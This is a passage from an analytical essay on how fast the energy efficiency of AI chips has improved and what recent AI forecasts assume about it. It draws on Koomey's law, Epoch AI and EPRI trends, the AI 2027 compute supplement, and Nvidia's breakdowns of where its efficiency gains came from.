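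The second premise, that parasitics reduce the energy each generation saves, therefore holds for the period from the 1990s to now, mostly through smaller shrinks. It is much weaker for the last few nodes individually. A forecast that extends the 24% annual rate from 1997 to 2022 is too high for the transistors' part. A rate of 10 to 15% is in line with what TSMC says it is delivering, and only the roadmaps' more pessimistic projections for the 2030s support a rate as low as 5%.

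## What AI forecasts assume about hardware efficiency

AI forecasters usually fit a trend to the FLOP per joule of past finished chips and extend it, and they rarely start from the transistor. The rates they use range from about 16% to 52% a year, all above the 10 to 15% that matches TSMC's recent claims. The forecasts aren't necessarily too high, because finished chips also gain from better design and shorter number formats. Whether a forecast assumes the old savings from shrinking transistors, as the third premise claims, depends on the chips and years behind its trend.

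### Koomey's law

The best-known trend takes its name from the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. In 2011 he and three colleagues reported that the number of computations per joule, for computers running at full output, had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s. A doubling time of T years is equivalent to a yearly gain of

2^(1/T) − 1

so 1.57 years means 55% a year. By 2000 the total gain was more than ten-billionfold, as Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD wrote in Electronic Design in 2016.

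Efficiency has grown more slowly since 2000. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reports that he went back to the 2011 data and found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000, or grew 31% a year. New data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower trend almost exactly. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Over a decade, efficiency would grow 14-fold at the new rate, compared with 83-fold at the old one.

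Efficiency gains in supercomputers have slowed similarly. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the best efficiency among high-performance computers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, or 35% a year. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) gives the top efficiency in the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers, as 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 and 65 billion in 2023. It doubled about every two and a half years, with little improvement in the latest lists.

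The recent stall is weak evidence about AI chips, because the ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, which AI doesn't need. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia's 64-bit performance has fallen since the H100 of 2022, presumably because its designers used the chip area for shorter number formats.

Koomey and Naffziger thought efficiency in typical use had become more important than efficiency at full output, since most computers sit idle for most of the day. On AMD's laptops, typical-use efficiency was still doubling every 1.7 years. But AI chips in data centres run almost constantly, so the slower trend in full-output efficiency is the relevant one for them.

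*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that efficiency gains will flatten further as chips approach a CMOS floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation, a seventh of what the H100 uses in FP16. Whether such a floor exists, and at what energy, is a separate question from how efficiency has changed so far.

### Three rates for AI chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has published two efficiency trends that forecasters often use. The lower one, 26% a year, comes from *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Hobbhahn and colleagues collected 47 chips that researchers had used in notable machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. For the 43 with enough data, FLOP per joule doubled every 3.0 years, with an interval of 2.7 to 3.3 years, or 23 to 29% a year. For graphics processors (GPUs) in general, it doubled slightly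 faster, every 2.7 years.

These figures are for FP32 on a chip's general-purpose circuits, but most AI arithmetic now runs on tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step. In FP32, the most efficient chip in the sample is Nvidia's L40, at 0.30 trillion FLOP per joule. The H100, the leading AI chip of its time, reaches only about 0.09 trillion in FP32, but it runs FP16 on its tensor cores about 15 times as fast. By the measure behind the 26%, the L40 is therefore about three times as efficient as the H100.

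Epoch AI's higher figure, 40% a year, is for leading chips in FP16 on tensor cores. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, describes the sample as nine widely used chips since 2019 and gives an interval of 30 to 60%. Over five years, efficiency would increase 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 10.5-fold at 60%, so the nine chips give only a rough estimate of the trend. EPRI considers the 26% figure statistically more robust and the 40% figure more representative of the chips that AI companies buy.

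Del Sozzo and colleagues give a much higher estimate. They took Nvidia's best data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that FLOP per joule rose 55% a year, which is also the original rate of Koomey's law. They used FP32 speed for the early chips, which had no 16-bit circuits, then FP16 speed, and finally FP16 speed on tensor cores.

They defend this pooling by arguing that all of these circuits compete for the same space on a chip, so an analyst who separates them misses part of the progress. That is a good argument for pooling when describing past progress but a poor one when extrapolating it, because 16-bit circuits and tensor cores together raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold, and a chip can only gain them once. At 55% a year, efficiency rises about 2,800-fold in 18 years. Removing the tenfold gain leaves a 280-fold rise, or 37% a year. The calculation is rough, but it removes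 most of the disagreement with Epoch AI's 40%.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides a check at the level of whole systems, with data on 500 of them from 2019 to 2025. Computing performance doubled every nine months and power needs doubled every year. Performance therefore grew by a factor of 2.52 a year and power by a factor of 2, which implies an efficiency gain of 26% a year. This result is sensitive to rounding, since a performance doubling time of nine and a half months would give 20%.

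| | Yearly gain in FLOP per joule | What it covers | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law, original | 55% | computers at full output | 1940s onwards |
| Koomey, re-analysis | 31% | the same, after 2000 | 2000 onwards |
| Prieto and colleagues | 35% | most efficient supercomputers | 2008–2023 |
| Epoch AI, broad sample | 26% | 43 AI chips, FP32 | 2010–2023 |
| Epoch AI, leading chips | 40% | nine AI chips, FP16 on tensor cores | since 2019 |
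| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 55% | best Nvidia GPU of each year, mixed circuits | 2007–2025 |
| Pilz and colleagues | 26% (implied) | whole AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 |

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have revised its figures since. Its *AI energy use*, with entries up to September 2026, still gives an efficiency improvement of roughly 40% a year. *Trends in AI*, an Epoch AI dashboard updated in November 2026, tracks performance per dollar but not per joule. The group's chip database has grown to over 180 entries. It includes a GPU or one of Google's AI chips if someone has trained a notable model on it or a major cloud company rents it out for such work. A trend fitted to all of these would again give a rarely used chip as much weight as the H100, which is Del Sozzo and colleagues' main complaint about the broad samples.

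All the chip-level rates are based on the maximum speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, divided by rated power. Real chips reach neither figure exactly. This doesn't affect the trend if the ratio between rated and real efficiency stays the same, but slow progress in memory is a reason to doubt that it does. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per watt, the rate at which a chip can fetch data for a given power, rose only 19% a year. Chips often have to wait for data when generating text, so energy per word may have improved more slowly than FLOP per joule.

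### The projection to 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI needed an efficiency rate to project how much power the largest training runs will draw in 2030. For their low scenario they took the plain average of 26% and 40%, which is 33% a year. For the high scenario they assumed that developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training within five years, and that this would double efficiency on top of the other gains:

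1.33 × 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.53

They give this as 52%. Over five years the low scenario multiplies efficiency by 4.2 and the high one by about 8.

This calculation doesn't include voltage, capacitance or manufacturing node. It implicitly includes gains from transistors, because they helped produce the trends, but the forecasters don't say what share of the improvement they expect from transistors. They state that the theoretical limits on efficiency won't constrain progress for at least another decade.

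Averaging the two trends is hard to justify technically. One trend describes ordinary FP32 circuits in a mixed group of chips, the other describes tensor cores in leading chips, and nothing suggests that future AI chips will fall halfway between them. The white paper presents the two rates as plausible reference scenarios and warns against treating them as bounds.

Because it uses the average of 33% a year, the low scenario already includes a slowdown from the 40% a year that EPRI and Epoch AI use in their worked example of past growth in power demand. After five years, it puts efficiency at 4.2 times its starting level instead of 5.4, which is 23% lower. That reduction wasn't derived from contacts or wires, but it matters to anyone who wants to lower the forecast to account for parasitics, because 33% isn't the rate for leading chips.

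The gap between the scenarios comes entirely from the number format, so parasitics have little to do with it. EPRI and Epoch AI caution that the gain may fall short of the doubling on the data sheet, because training in 8 bits may work less well or keep the chips less busy.

The forecasts also assume that the power used by everything around the chip stays in proportion to the chip's own. A server uses roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone, and cooling and other loads in the building add 10 to 30% to the server's power. At the midpoint of that range, the chips account for about 42% of the total, close to Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate that GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centres.

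Suppose a new chip does twice as many operations per joule. Total energy per operation halves if the energy used by the other equipment for each operation also halves, but it falls by only 20% if that energy stays the same. The actual reduction is probably somewhere in between, and a chip-level rate of improvement doesn't show where.

### The chips in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems far surpass human researchers by the end of 2027. Its supplement on computing, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), is unusual in naming the manufacturing processes it relies on. It assumes that "chip efficiency", meaning computing speed per unit of chip area rather than FLOP per joule, will rise by a factor of 1.35 a year. Dean takes this rate from Epoch AI's historical trends. It is equivalent to a doubling every 2.3 years, which Epoch AI found for the FP32 speed of AI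 chips.

Dean checks the rate against Nvidia's products. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second. In 2025 he projected that a later chip, Rubin, would perform 6 × 10¹⁵ per second with 2.4 times as much silicon. Speed per unit of area would then rise by a factor of 6/2.4 = 2.5 in three years, or about 1.36 per year.

Rubin would have to be 2.4 times as fast as its predecessor, the B200. Dean attributes a factor of 1.2 to more silicon, 1.7 to the move from TSMC's N4 node to N3, and 1.1 to other improvements, which multiply to only 2.2. The 1.7 is an explicit estimate of the gain from better transistors. Dean expects most of it to come from packing transistors more densely, which also increases power draw per unit of area. It is therefore not an equal gain in FLOP per joule, which would be wildly optimistic for a single node.

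His energy assumptions are in a separate table, which counts the peak power of the data centre for each chip.

| Chip | FP16 operations per second | Data-centre power | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| B200 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,700 W | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| Rubin (2025 projection) | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 3,300 W | 1.8 × 10¹² |

Dean therefore expected the step to N3 to improve energy efficiency by only about 25%. TSMC claims that N3E uses 30% less power than N5, the family that includes N4, and that alone would improve efficiency by about 40%. So Dean's forecast, which relies on a new node more explicitly than the others do, assumes a smaller energy saving from it than TSMC advertises. The table implies that efficiency improves by 16% a year between the H100's main years of use and Rubin's, four years later.

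In another line of the forecast, data-centre power per H100-equivalent (computing speed equal to one H100) falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 550 watts in 2027. That is an efficiency gain of 24% a year, close to the 26% trend Dean cites for it. Part of the decline arises because many of the chips shipped in 2023 were older and less efficient than the H100. The 2027 figure matches the table's figure for Rubin, 3,300 watts divided by six.

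According to EPRI, the B200 is 127% faster than the H100 and has a rated power of 1,000 watts instead of 700. FLOP per joule therefore rose by 59% (the white paper gives 62%), or 26% a year over the two years between them, so Dean's 47% was a little low. Google's sixth-generation AI chip improved on its predecessor's efficiency by more, 67% in just over a year.

Dean points out that TSMC makes the H100 and the B200 on the same class of node. Almost none of the 59% gain therefore came from smaller transistors. Parasitics reduce the savings from shrinking transistors, so they can't have taken much away from this gain.

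Del Sozzo and colleagues list the next chip, the B300 of 2025, at 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 1,100 watts, a power figure they estimated from the specifications of a larger system. Speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so the B300's FP16 speed should be about 2,250 trillion operations per second, the same as the B200's. Since the B300 uses 10% more power, its FP16 efficiency would be about 9% lower than the B200's.

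In FP4, however, the B300 reaches 14,000 trillion operations per second, compared with about 9,000 for the B200 by the same doubling rule. This is a gain of 41% in operations per joule in one year. Nvidia concentrated its improvements on the shortest format. In FP16, the gain from the H100 to the B300 is only 13% a year, so an analyst who fits a trend to FP16 alone will now see a slowdown that is not caused by resistance or capacitance.

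### Forecasts of electricity and price

Some forecasts include no figure for FLOP per joule. According to EPRI, the International Energy Agency's 2025 forecast expects data centres worldwide to use twice as much electricity by 2030, a rise of about 15% a year, and use by AI-focused centres could quadruple. Readers can't work out the growth in computing from electricity use alone, because four times the electricity could mean eight times the computing at twice the efficiency, or forty times at ten times the efficiency.

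The white paper estimates total AI power using methods that treat efficiency differently. One method takes the annual growth in the computing capacity of installed Nvidia chips, a factor of 2.3, and divides it by 1.4 to account for efficiency gains, so power grows by a factor of 1.64 a year. Slower efficiency gains would raise this forecast. Another method assumes that chip production rises by 70% a year and that power grows at the same rate. It requires an assumption about the power of each chip, but not a trend in FLOP per joule.

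A third method starts from investment, and there the assumption is easy to miss. It holds the power bought with each dollar constant:

watts per dollar = (FLOP per second per dollar) / (FLOP per second per watt)

EPRI and Epoch AI reason that performance per dollar has been rising by 30% a year and performance per watt by 40%, so the power needed per dollar spent on chips stays roughly constant. At those rates, it would fall by 7% a year (1.30/1.40 = 0.93). With Epoch AI's newer estimate that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, it would instead rise by 6% a year. If efficiency gains then slowed to 20% a year, it would rise by 24% a year, and a given budget would buy chips that need far more power than the forecast allows for.

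Epoch AI measured the 49% over a short period, from 2023 to 2025, with an interval of 36 to 66%. It counted bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a shorter format doesn't count as progress by itself. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

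Prices also reflect profit margins and shortages, so growth in performance per dollar can slow even if transistors don't get worse. Dean projects that performance per dollar will rise by a factor of about 1.4 a year on average but only 1.2 in 2027, because he expects AI companies to compete harder for chips.

Parasitics might affect price more than energy, because designers can compensate for resistance by adding silicon instead of raising the voltage. A forecast of FLOP per dollar would then need a larger correction than a forecast of FLOP per joule.

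| Projection | Yearly gain in FLOP per joule | Horizon | Basis | Gains from transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, low | 33% | 2030 | average of two fitted trends | implied |
| EPRI, high | 52% | 2030 | the same, plus 8-bit training | implied |
| EPRI, from investment | 40% | 2030 | fitted trend, offset by falling prices | implied |
| Dean, per H100-equivalent | 24% | 2027 | fitted trend of 26% | implied |
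| Dean, chip by chip | 16% | 2027–28 | reported and projected Nvidia chips | stated (N4 to N3) |

### What a fitted trend already contains

Like TSMC's power figures, a trend fitted to finished chips already includes the effect of parasitics. The yearly improvement in FLOP per joule can be written as

g = s × p × o

where s is the gain that devices would bring if parasitics took a constant share, p is a factor below 1 for the growing share that they actually take, and o is the gain from everything else. A fit to finished chips gives only the product g.

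In a hypothetical example, s is 1.20, p is 0.96 and o is 1.215, so their product, g, is 1.40. If parasitics keep worsening at the same pace, p stays at 0.96, the 40% trend continues, and the forecast needs no correction for parasitics. If the yearly loss doubles, p becomes 0.92 and g falls to 1.34. The forecast is then 6 percentage points too high, which reflects only the added loss because the trend already includes the original 4%. The trend also fails if s or o declines while p stays the same.

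In a device model, by contrast, an engineer starts with the capacitance and voltage of an ideal transistor and applies a scaling rule to calculate the energy of a future chip. If the rule leaves out contacts and wires, as the ideal shrinks in earlier sections did, the result is too optimistic until the engineer adds them. The argument for lowering AI forecasts relies on the same reasoning. Dean's factor of 1.7 for N3 comes closest to a device model, but even there the energy figures are based on data for real chips and a modest 25% improvement for the next chip.

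How well a fitted trend applies to the future depends on how similar the years it covers are to the years ahead. Epoch AI's 40% trend begins in 2019, long after Dennard scaling ended and well after thin copper wires had become a problem. Its 26% trend covers 2010 to 2023. Both include the slower voltage cuts and smaller shrinks of those years. Most of the data behind the original Koomey's law, however, come from decades when voltage could still fall and contacts had enough space.

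In its summary of the work with EPRI, Epoch AI cites Koomey's law as support for expecting efficiency to stay on trend. Only the slower, post-2000 version of the law supports that. Its rate of 31% is between the rates of 26% and 40%, whereas the original law's 55% is higher than even the rate in the scenario with 8-bit training.

Taken literally, the third premise is false for these forecasts, because none of them assumes the savings of the Dennard era. They assume that the combined improvement from transistors, circuit design and everything else will continue at about its recent pace until 2027 or 2030. If parasitics worsen no faster than they have since 2010 and the other improvements hold up, the forecasts need no correction for parasitics.

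## Where past efficiency gains came from, and which can continue

Better transistors have improved the efficiency of AI chips by roughly 10% a year. Most of the remaining gain came from shorter number formats and circuits that multiply whole matrices. Designers have already made most of the gains possible from those two changes, so a forecast that extends the past trend could be too high even if contacts and wires get no worse.

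### Nvidia's own breakdown

The best-known breakdown comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. His conference keynote *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compared Nvidia's K20X of 2012 with the H100 of 2022. The top speed of a single chip at running AI models rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second to 4,000 trillion, about a thousandfold. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which is about 5,000 times as fast as the K20X.

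| Source of the gain in speed | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

"Complex instructions" are mainly tensor-core instructions. Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. In Dally's example, which uses energy figures for a 45-nanometre process, this overhead takes about 30 picojoules, while an FP16 multiply-add takes 1.5. A tensor-core instruction does as much arithmetic as about 70 multiply-adds with the same overhead, so the overhead falls from 2,000% of the energy used for arithmetic to 22%, or 16% for 8-bit integers.

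Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's version requires two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to be zero, and doubles the rated speed.

The gains from process technology, 2.5x in ten years and 3x in twelve, both work out to 9.6% a year. Better transistors supplied 13% of the gain in speed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Dally puts the energy efficiency gain from the K20X to the B200 at 1,250 times, or 81% a year. This is about a quarter of the speed gain, so the B200 must draw about four times the power. Doubling the silicon doubled both speed and power, so it didn't improve FLOP per joule. The other doubling of power comes from higher power per square millimetre, and Dally doesn't say which of his factors caused it. The manufacturing process is a likely cause, because shrinking transistors at constant voltage raises power density. If the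 process caused all of it, better transistors improved efficiency only about 1.5-fold in twelve years, or about 3% a year.

That is probably too low. The chips moved from 28 nanometres to 16, 7 and then 5, and three steps at TSMC's usual 30% energy saving would cut energy use by a factor of 2.9. So the process may well have contributed nearly as much to energy efficiency as to speed.

### Checking the split against rated speeds

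Epoch AI lists each chip's speed separately for each number format and type of circuit. Combining these speeds with Dally's figures for 8-bit arithmetic makes it possible to break down the same thousandfold gain in a second way.

| Step | Trillion operations per second | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| K20X, FP32 | 3.9 | |
| H100, FP32 | 67 | 17 |
| H100, FP16, ordinary circuits | about 130 | 2 |
| H100, FP16, tensor cores | 990 | 7.5 |
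| H100, FP8, tensor cores | 2,000 | 2 |
| H100, FP8, counting sparsity | 4,000 | 2 |

Number formats contributed a factor of 4 here, rather than Dally's 16. His figure matches a rule he gave in the same keynote, that the energy of a multiplication is proportional to the square of the number of bits (StatNano 2023, reposting an IEEE Spectrum article). Going from 32 bits to 8 should save a factor of 4², or 16. But each halving of the bits only doubled rated speed, since a chip also has to move the numbers and add them up.

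The larger difference is in the gain that remains when the number format and type of circuit stay fixed. FP32 speed rose 17-fold from the K20X to the H100, far more than the 2.5-fold gain Dally attributes to the process. Part of this increase came from drawing more power, since the H100 is rated at 700 watts and the K20X, by the ratio above, at about 250. FP32 operations per joule therefore rose about sixfold in ten years, or about 20% a year.

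That sixfold gain includes both better transistors and every improvement in the design of ordinary circuits, so it is a rough upper limit on the transistors' contribution. Over the same decade, the best rated efficiency in any number format rose about 360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better transistors therefore contributed at most 31% of the gain, or 16% if Dally's factor of 2.5 is right.

Smaller transistors also gave designers room for larger tensor cores without removing much else, a benefit that neither breakdown shows. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 had 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, and the H100 has 80 billion on almost the same area, according to Tirumala and Wong (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*. This matters more for speed and price than for FLOP per joule, because fitting more transistors on a chip doesn't save energy if each one uses as much as before.

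### A new generation on nearly the same process

Comparing the H100 with the B200 is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because the transistors hardly changed. Tirumala and Wong, both Nvidia engineers, list TSMC's 4N process for the H100 and 4NP for the B200. The Next Platform, a trade site, describes 4NP as a refinement of 4N and reports that Nvidia could not use TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

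FP16 FLOP per joule rose by 59% from the H100 to the B200, based on EPRI's speed and power figures. The B200 joins two chips, each about as large as manufacturing equipment can print, with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second. It has about twice the silicon of the H100 and 2.27 times the speed, but draws only 1.43 times the power. Each square millimetre of silicon therefore performs 15% more operations per second and draws 27% less power.

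Tirumala and Wong state that each processing unit on Nvidia's chip does twice as many FP16 multiply-adds per clock cycle as before. The remaining 14% of the speed gain comes from more units and a higher clock speed. Nvidia used much of the new silicon for tensor cores. In Epoch AI's listings, FP32 speed on ordinary circuits went from 67 trillion operations per second to between 62 and 90 trillion for the Blackwell generation, with twice the area. By that measure, FLOP per joule fell.

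The refined process must have helped a little. A full node saves about 30% of energy. If this refinement saved 10%, which may be a generous assumption, it would account for 23% of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale.

The 59% gain is based on a rated power of 1,000 watts for the B200. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) lists 1,200 watts, which would reduce the gain to 32% and raise the process's assumed share to 38%.

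The same article lists the B300 at 1,400 watts, on the same 4NP process, with up to 50% more speed in FP4. That is up to 29% more FP4 operations per joule. To get this gain, Nvidia reduced the chip's speed in 8-bit integer arithmetic and in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use.

For some uses Nvidia advertises a far larger gain, 25 times the energy efficiency of the H100. Tirumala and Wong's slides show that this figure compares a rack of 72 linked GPUs running a very large model in FP4 with older GPUs in groups of eight, connected by a slower network, when each user must get a new token every 50 milliseconds. The 59% gain and a doubling from the shorter number format explain about a factor of 3. If the older GPUs ran in FP8, the remaining factor of 8 would have to come from faster links, better memory and less waiting. These improvements help anyone serving that model, but they don't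 raise rated FLOP per joule.

### Rubin and Google's TPU

Rubin is a better test of a new node because it moves to N3. In Nvidia's 2024 roadmap, each Rubin GPU exchanges data with other GPUs at 3,600 gigabytes per second, twice the B200's rate, and uses a newer type of stacked memory. Dean projected a gain of about 25% in FP16 operations per joule, less than N3 alone should provide. If he is right, faster memory and links, or more chip area for short number formats, will have offset some of the transistors' energy savings.

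Rubin Ultra, planned for the second half of 2027, couples two Rubin GPUs. heise online's *Nvidia* notes that this doubles computing power and potentially power consumption too, so FLOP per joule would stay about the same. The much larger figures in Nvidia's presentations describe whole systems. *GTC 2026 Keynote* (2026), a summary of one such presentation, says the Rubin generation produces 350 times as many tokens per second as the H100's generation, and attributes this to 35 times the bandwidth between GPUs in a rack.

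Google's chips allow a cruder check. The TPU v6e reaches 920 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format that AI developers often use instead of FP16. That is 4.6 times the v5e's 200 trillion, and EPRI's figure of 67% better energy efficiency implies that the v6e uses 2.75 times the power. Even if Google had moved to a full new node between the two, a 30% energy saving would explain only a 1.43-fold improvement in efficiency, out of a total of 1.67-fold. At least 30% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, must have come from other sources.

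### Where the energy goes

In 2014 Mark Horowitz, a Stanford engineer, published a table of the energy that basic operations use on a 45-nanometre chip. Computer architects still reproduce it. Dally did so in 2023, adding his own figure for larger on-chip memories.

| Operation at 45 nanometres | Picojoules |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply and add in FP16 | 1.5 |
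| Multiply and add in FP32 | 4.6 |
| Read 32 bits from an 8-kilobyte on-chip memory | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from an on-chip memory of several megabytes | 50 |
| Read 32 bits from off-chip memory (DRAM) | 640 |

One read from DRAM took as much energy as about 140 FP32 multiply-adds. The energy needed to read on-chip memory depends mostly on the memory's size, since a larger memory has longer wires.

These numbers are now badly out of date. In Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026), Dally puts the energy of a multiply-add in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, at 10 femtojoules (0.01 picojoules), and that of fetching the data from external memory at about 1,000 times as much. An FP32 multiply-add in Horowitz's table used 460 times as much energy as the NVFP4 one. By the square rule, cutting 32 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 64. The remaining factor of 7 would be due to better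 transistors, lower voltage and better circuits. Over the roughly 15 years between the 45-nanometre node and recent ones, that is an efficiency gain of about 14% a year, close to what TSMC's figures suggest.

Fetching data from DRAM has improved less. If Dally's figure refers to one 4-bit number, a fetch now takes 2.5 picojoules per bit, compared with 20 in the table, an eightfold improvement. He explained that most of the energy is used to move the bit from the memory cell to the GPU's pins, and little to read the cell. Mathuriya and colleagues agree that wiring in the package and inside the DRAM uses most of the energy. As with on-chip wires, smaller transistors reduce this energy only if they allow a lower voltage.

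These figures give a rough energy budget for the B200 at full speed. In FP4, without counting sparsity, it does about 9,000 trillion operations per second, or 4,500 trillion multiply-adds. At 1,000 watts, that is 222 femtojoules per multiply-add. Memory delivers up to 8 terabytes per second, or 16 trillion 4-bit numbers, so at 10 picojoules per number the memory traffic uses 160 watts. The links to other GPUs carry 1.8 terabytes per second, and their energy use is assumed in the table to be 5 picojoules per bit.

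| Item | Femtojoules per FP4 multiply-add | Share | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5% | transistors, voltage, number of bits |
| Off-chip memory | 36 | 16% | wire length, voltage, how often the chip reuses each number |
| Links to other chips | 16 | 7% | distance, type of link |
| Everything else on the chip | 160 | 72% | transistors, on-chip wires, voltage, design |

"Everything else" includes on-chip memory, wires, instruction handling, the clock signal and leakage. Its figure is rough, because it comes from subtracting approximate numbers and because Dally's 10 femtojoules may be for a newer process than the B200's. Still, arithmetic would be a small part of the total even if it took three times as much energy. At the wire energy calculated earlier, moving a 4-bit number one millimetre takes 100 femtojoules, ten times as much as multiplying it.

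So transistors affect most of this budget, but rarely alone. Mamaluy and colleagues cite estimates that devices account for up to about half of a digital system's dissipation and interconnect for up to half. They also give 0.1 to 5 picojoules for the logic of one digital multiply-add and 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for a whole system. Both ranges are far above the figures here, partly because they cover longer number formats and partly because figures based on rated speed understate the energy per operation of a chip that often waits for data.

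Some energy savings don't require better transistors or wires. For example, a chip can use each number more times after fetching it, or do more multiplications with each instruction.

### Shorter numbers and larger instructions

A 4-bit format has only 16 codes. With evenly spaced integers, the worst rounding error is 33%, because 1.5 has to become either 1 or 2. Dally shows that a 4-bit floating-point format reduces this to 13%, and a format whose values are spaced by equal ratios reduces it to 9%. Chips also store a scale factor for each small group of numbers, so the 16 codes cover the range the group uses. On a test chip that Nvidia researchers built, this scaling added just 0.8% to the energy.

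The results are surprisingly good. Tirumala and Wong report that a model with 340 billion weights scored 81.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both in 16 bits and after conversion to FP4. A smaller model went from 64.2% to 64.5%. (MMLU is an easy test by now, and long chains of reasoning may tolerate less error.)

Number formats can't shrink much further. Three halvings took the industry from 32 bits to 4, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. Moving to 2-bit numbers, which have only four possible values, would cut the energy of multiplication by three-quarters under the square rule. But multiplication is about 5% of the energy budget, so most of the benefit would come from moving half as many bits. Running models could plausibly gain at most a factor of 2 from smaller formats. Training has more room to improve because developers still do much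 of it in 8 or 16 bits. Going from 16 to 4 could raise rated efficiency at least fourfold if the models still learned properly.

Matrix instructions offer even less room for improvement. Once the overhead is 16 to 22% of the useful energy, removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at most. The original gain took longer to achieve than "one-time" suggests. In Epoch AI's data, tensor cores run FP16 four times as fast as ordinary circuits on the V100 and its successor, the A100, and 7.5 times as fast on the H100. But designers can't keep giving tensor cores a larger share of the chip once they take up most of it.

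Sparsity might give another factor of 2. Dally thinks chips could skip more weights, and also skip zeros among the activations, the intermediate results a model computes as it runs. In 2026 he was more cautious, saying that skipping more would break up the regular patterns that make GPUs efficient and require extra control and data routing. Mixture-of-experts models, a related technique, use only some of their weights for each word-piece. This saves a great deal of energy by reducing the amount of computation, but it doesn't change FLOP per joule.

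### Stacked memory and optical links

GPUs already use stacks of DRAM placed beside the processor. Nvidia is exploring putting the DRAM on top of the processor, so that a bit travels a very short distance downwards instead of sideways across the package. Dally expects ten times the bandwidth at the same power, which means about a tenth of the energy per bit.

In the budget above, that would cut the energy of each multiply-add from 222 femtojoules to about 190, a 17% gain in efficiency. The gain would be much larger in text generation for a single user, where the chip uses each fetched weight only once. Fetching then takes 10 picojoules and everything else a small fraction of that, so the energy could fall almost tenfold. Companies already reduce this energy by serving many users at once and applying each fetched weight to all of them. The main difficulty is presumably heat, since the memory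 would sit on a processor that gives off a kilowatt.

Optical links can reduce a smaller part of the hardware's energy use. Signals weaken more in longer copper cables, and the circuits at each end use energy to compensate. Light in a fibre loses almost nothing over the length of a data centre, but converting the signal to light and back takes energy however short the link is, so optical links save energy only beyond some distance. *GTC 2026 Keynote* reports that Nvidia plans to use both copper and optical links to connect 576 GPUs, and later 1,152 for Feynman, the generation after Rubin.

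If links take 7% of a chip's energy, halving their energy use saves 3 or 4% of the total. The better argument for optical links is that they let more GPUs work closely together, which keeps each GPU busier. Mathuriya and colleagues point out that optical links don't help inside memory, because the light's wavelength is about 1,550 nanometres and the structures in a memory array are smaller than 100 nanometres.

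### Lower voltage and busier chips

Nvidia's test chip, made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, shows how much efficiency designers leave unused. At 0.46 volts it performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about ten times as many as the B200, which is made on a process of the same family. The comparison favours the test chip because it has no DRAM or links to other chips, and half of its input values were zero. Lowering the voltage from 0.70 to 0.46 volts accounts for a factor of (0.70/0.46)² = 2.3, since switching energy scales with the square of voltage.

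The catch is the amount of silicon. The test chip runs at 152 megahertz at the bottom of its range and 1,760 at the top, where the supply is 1.05 volts. Assuming that the lowest clock goes with the lowest voltage, each square millimetre does about 2 trillion operations per second at 0.46 volts. The B200 does almost three times as many per square millimetre, including all the area it spends on other things. (The delay formula used earlier predicts that the test chip would slow by a factor of 3.3 over this range, and the actual factor is 11.6, so the formula is too generous at very low voltages.)

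Buying three times the silicon to halve energy use would lose a lot of money at current prices, unless the company can't get more power at any price. Some companies are close to that point. EPRI puts the price of a B200 at $30,000 to $40,000 and its power draw, with the surrounding equipment, at close to 2,000 watts. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity costs about $5,600, so halving energy use would save $2,800. Much of Nvidia's price is profit, so the trade could look better in a few years. Cheaper silicon would help too, and that depends on how densely manufacturers can pack transistors.

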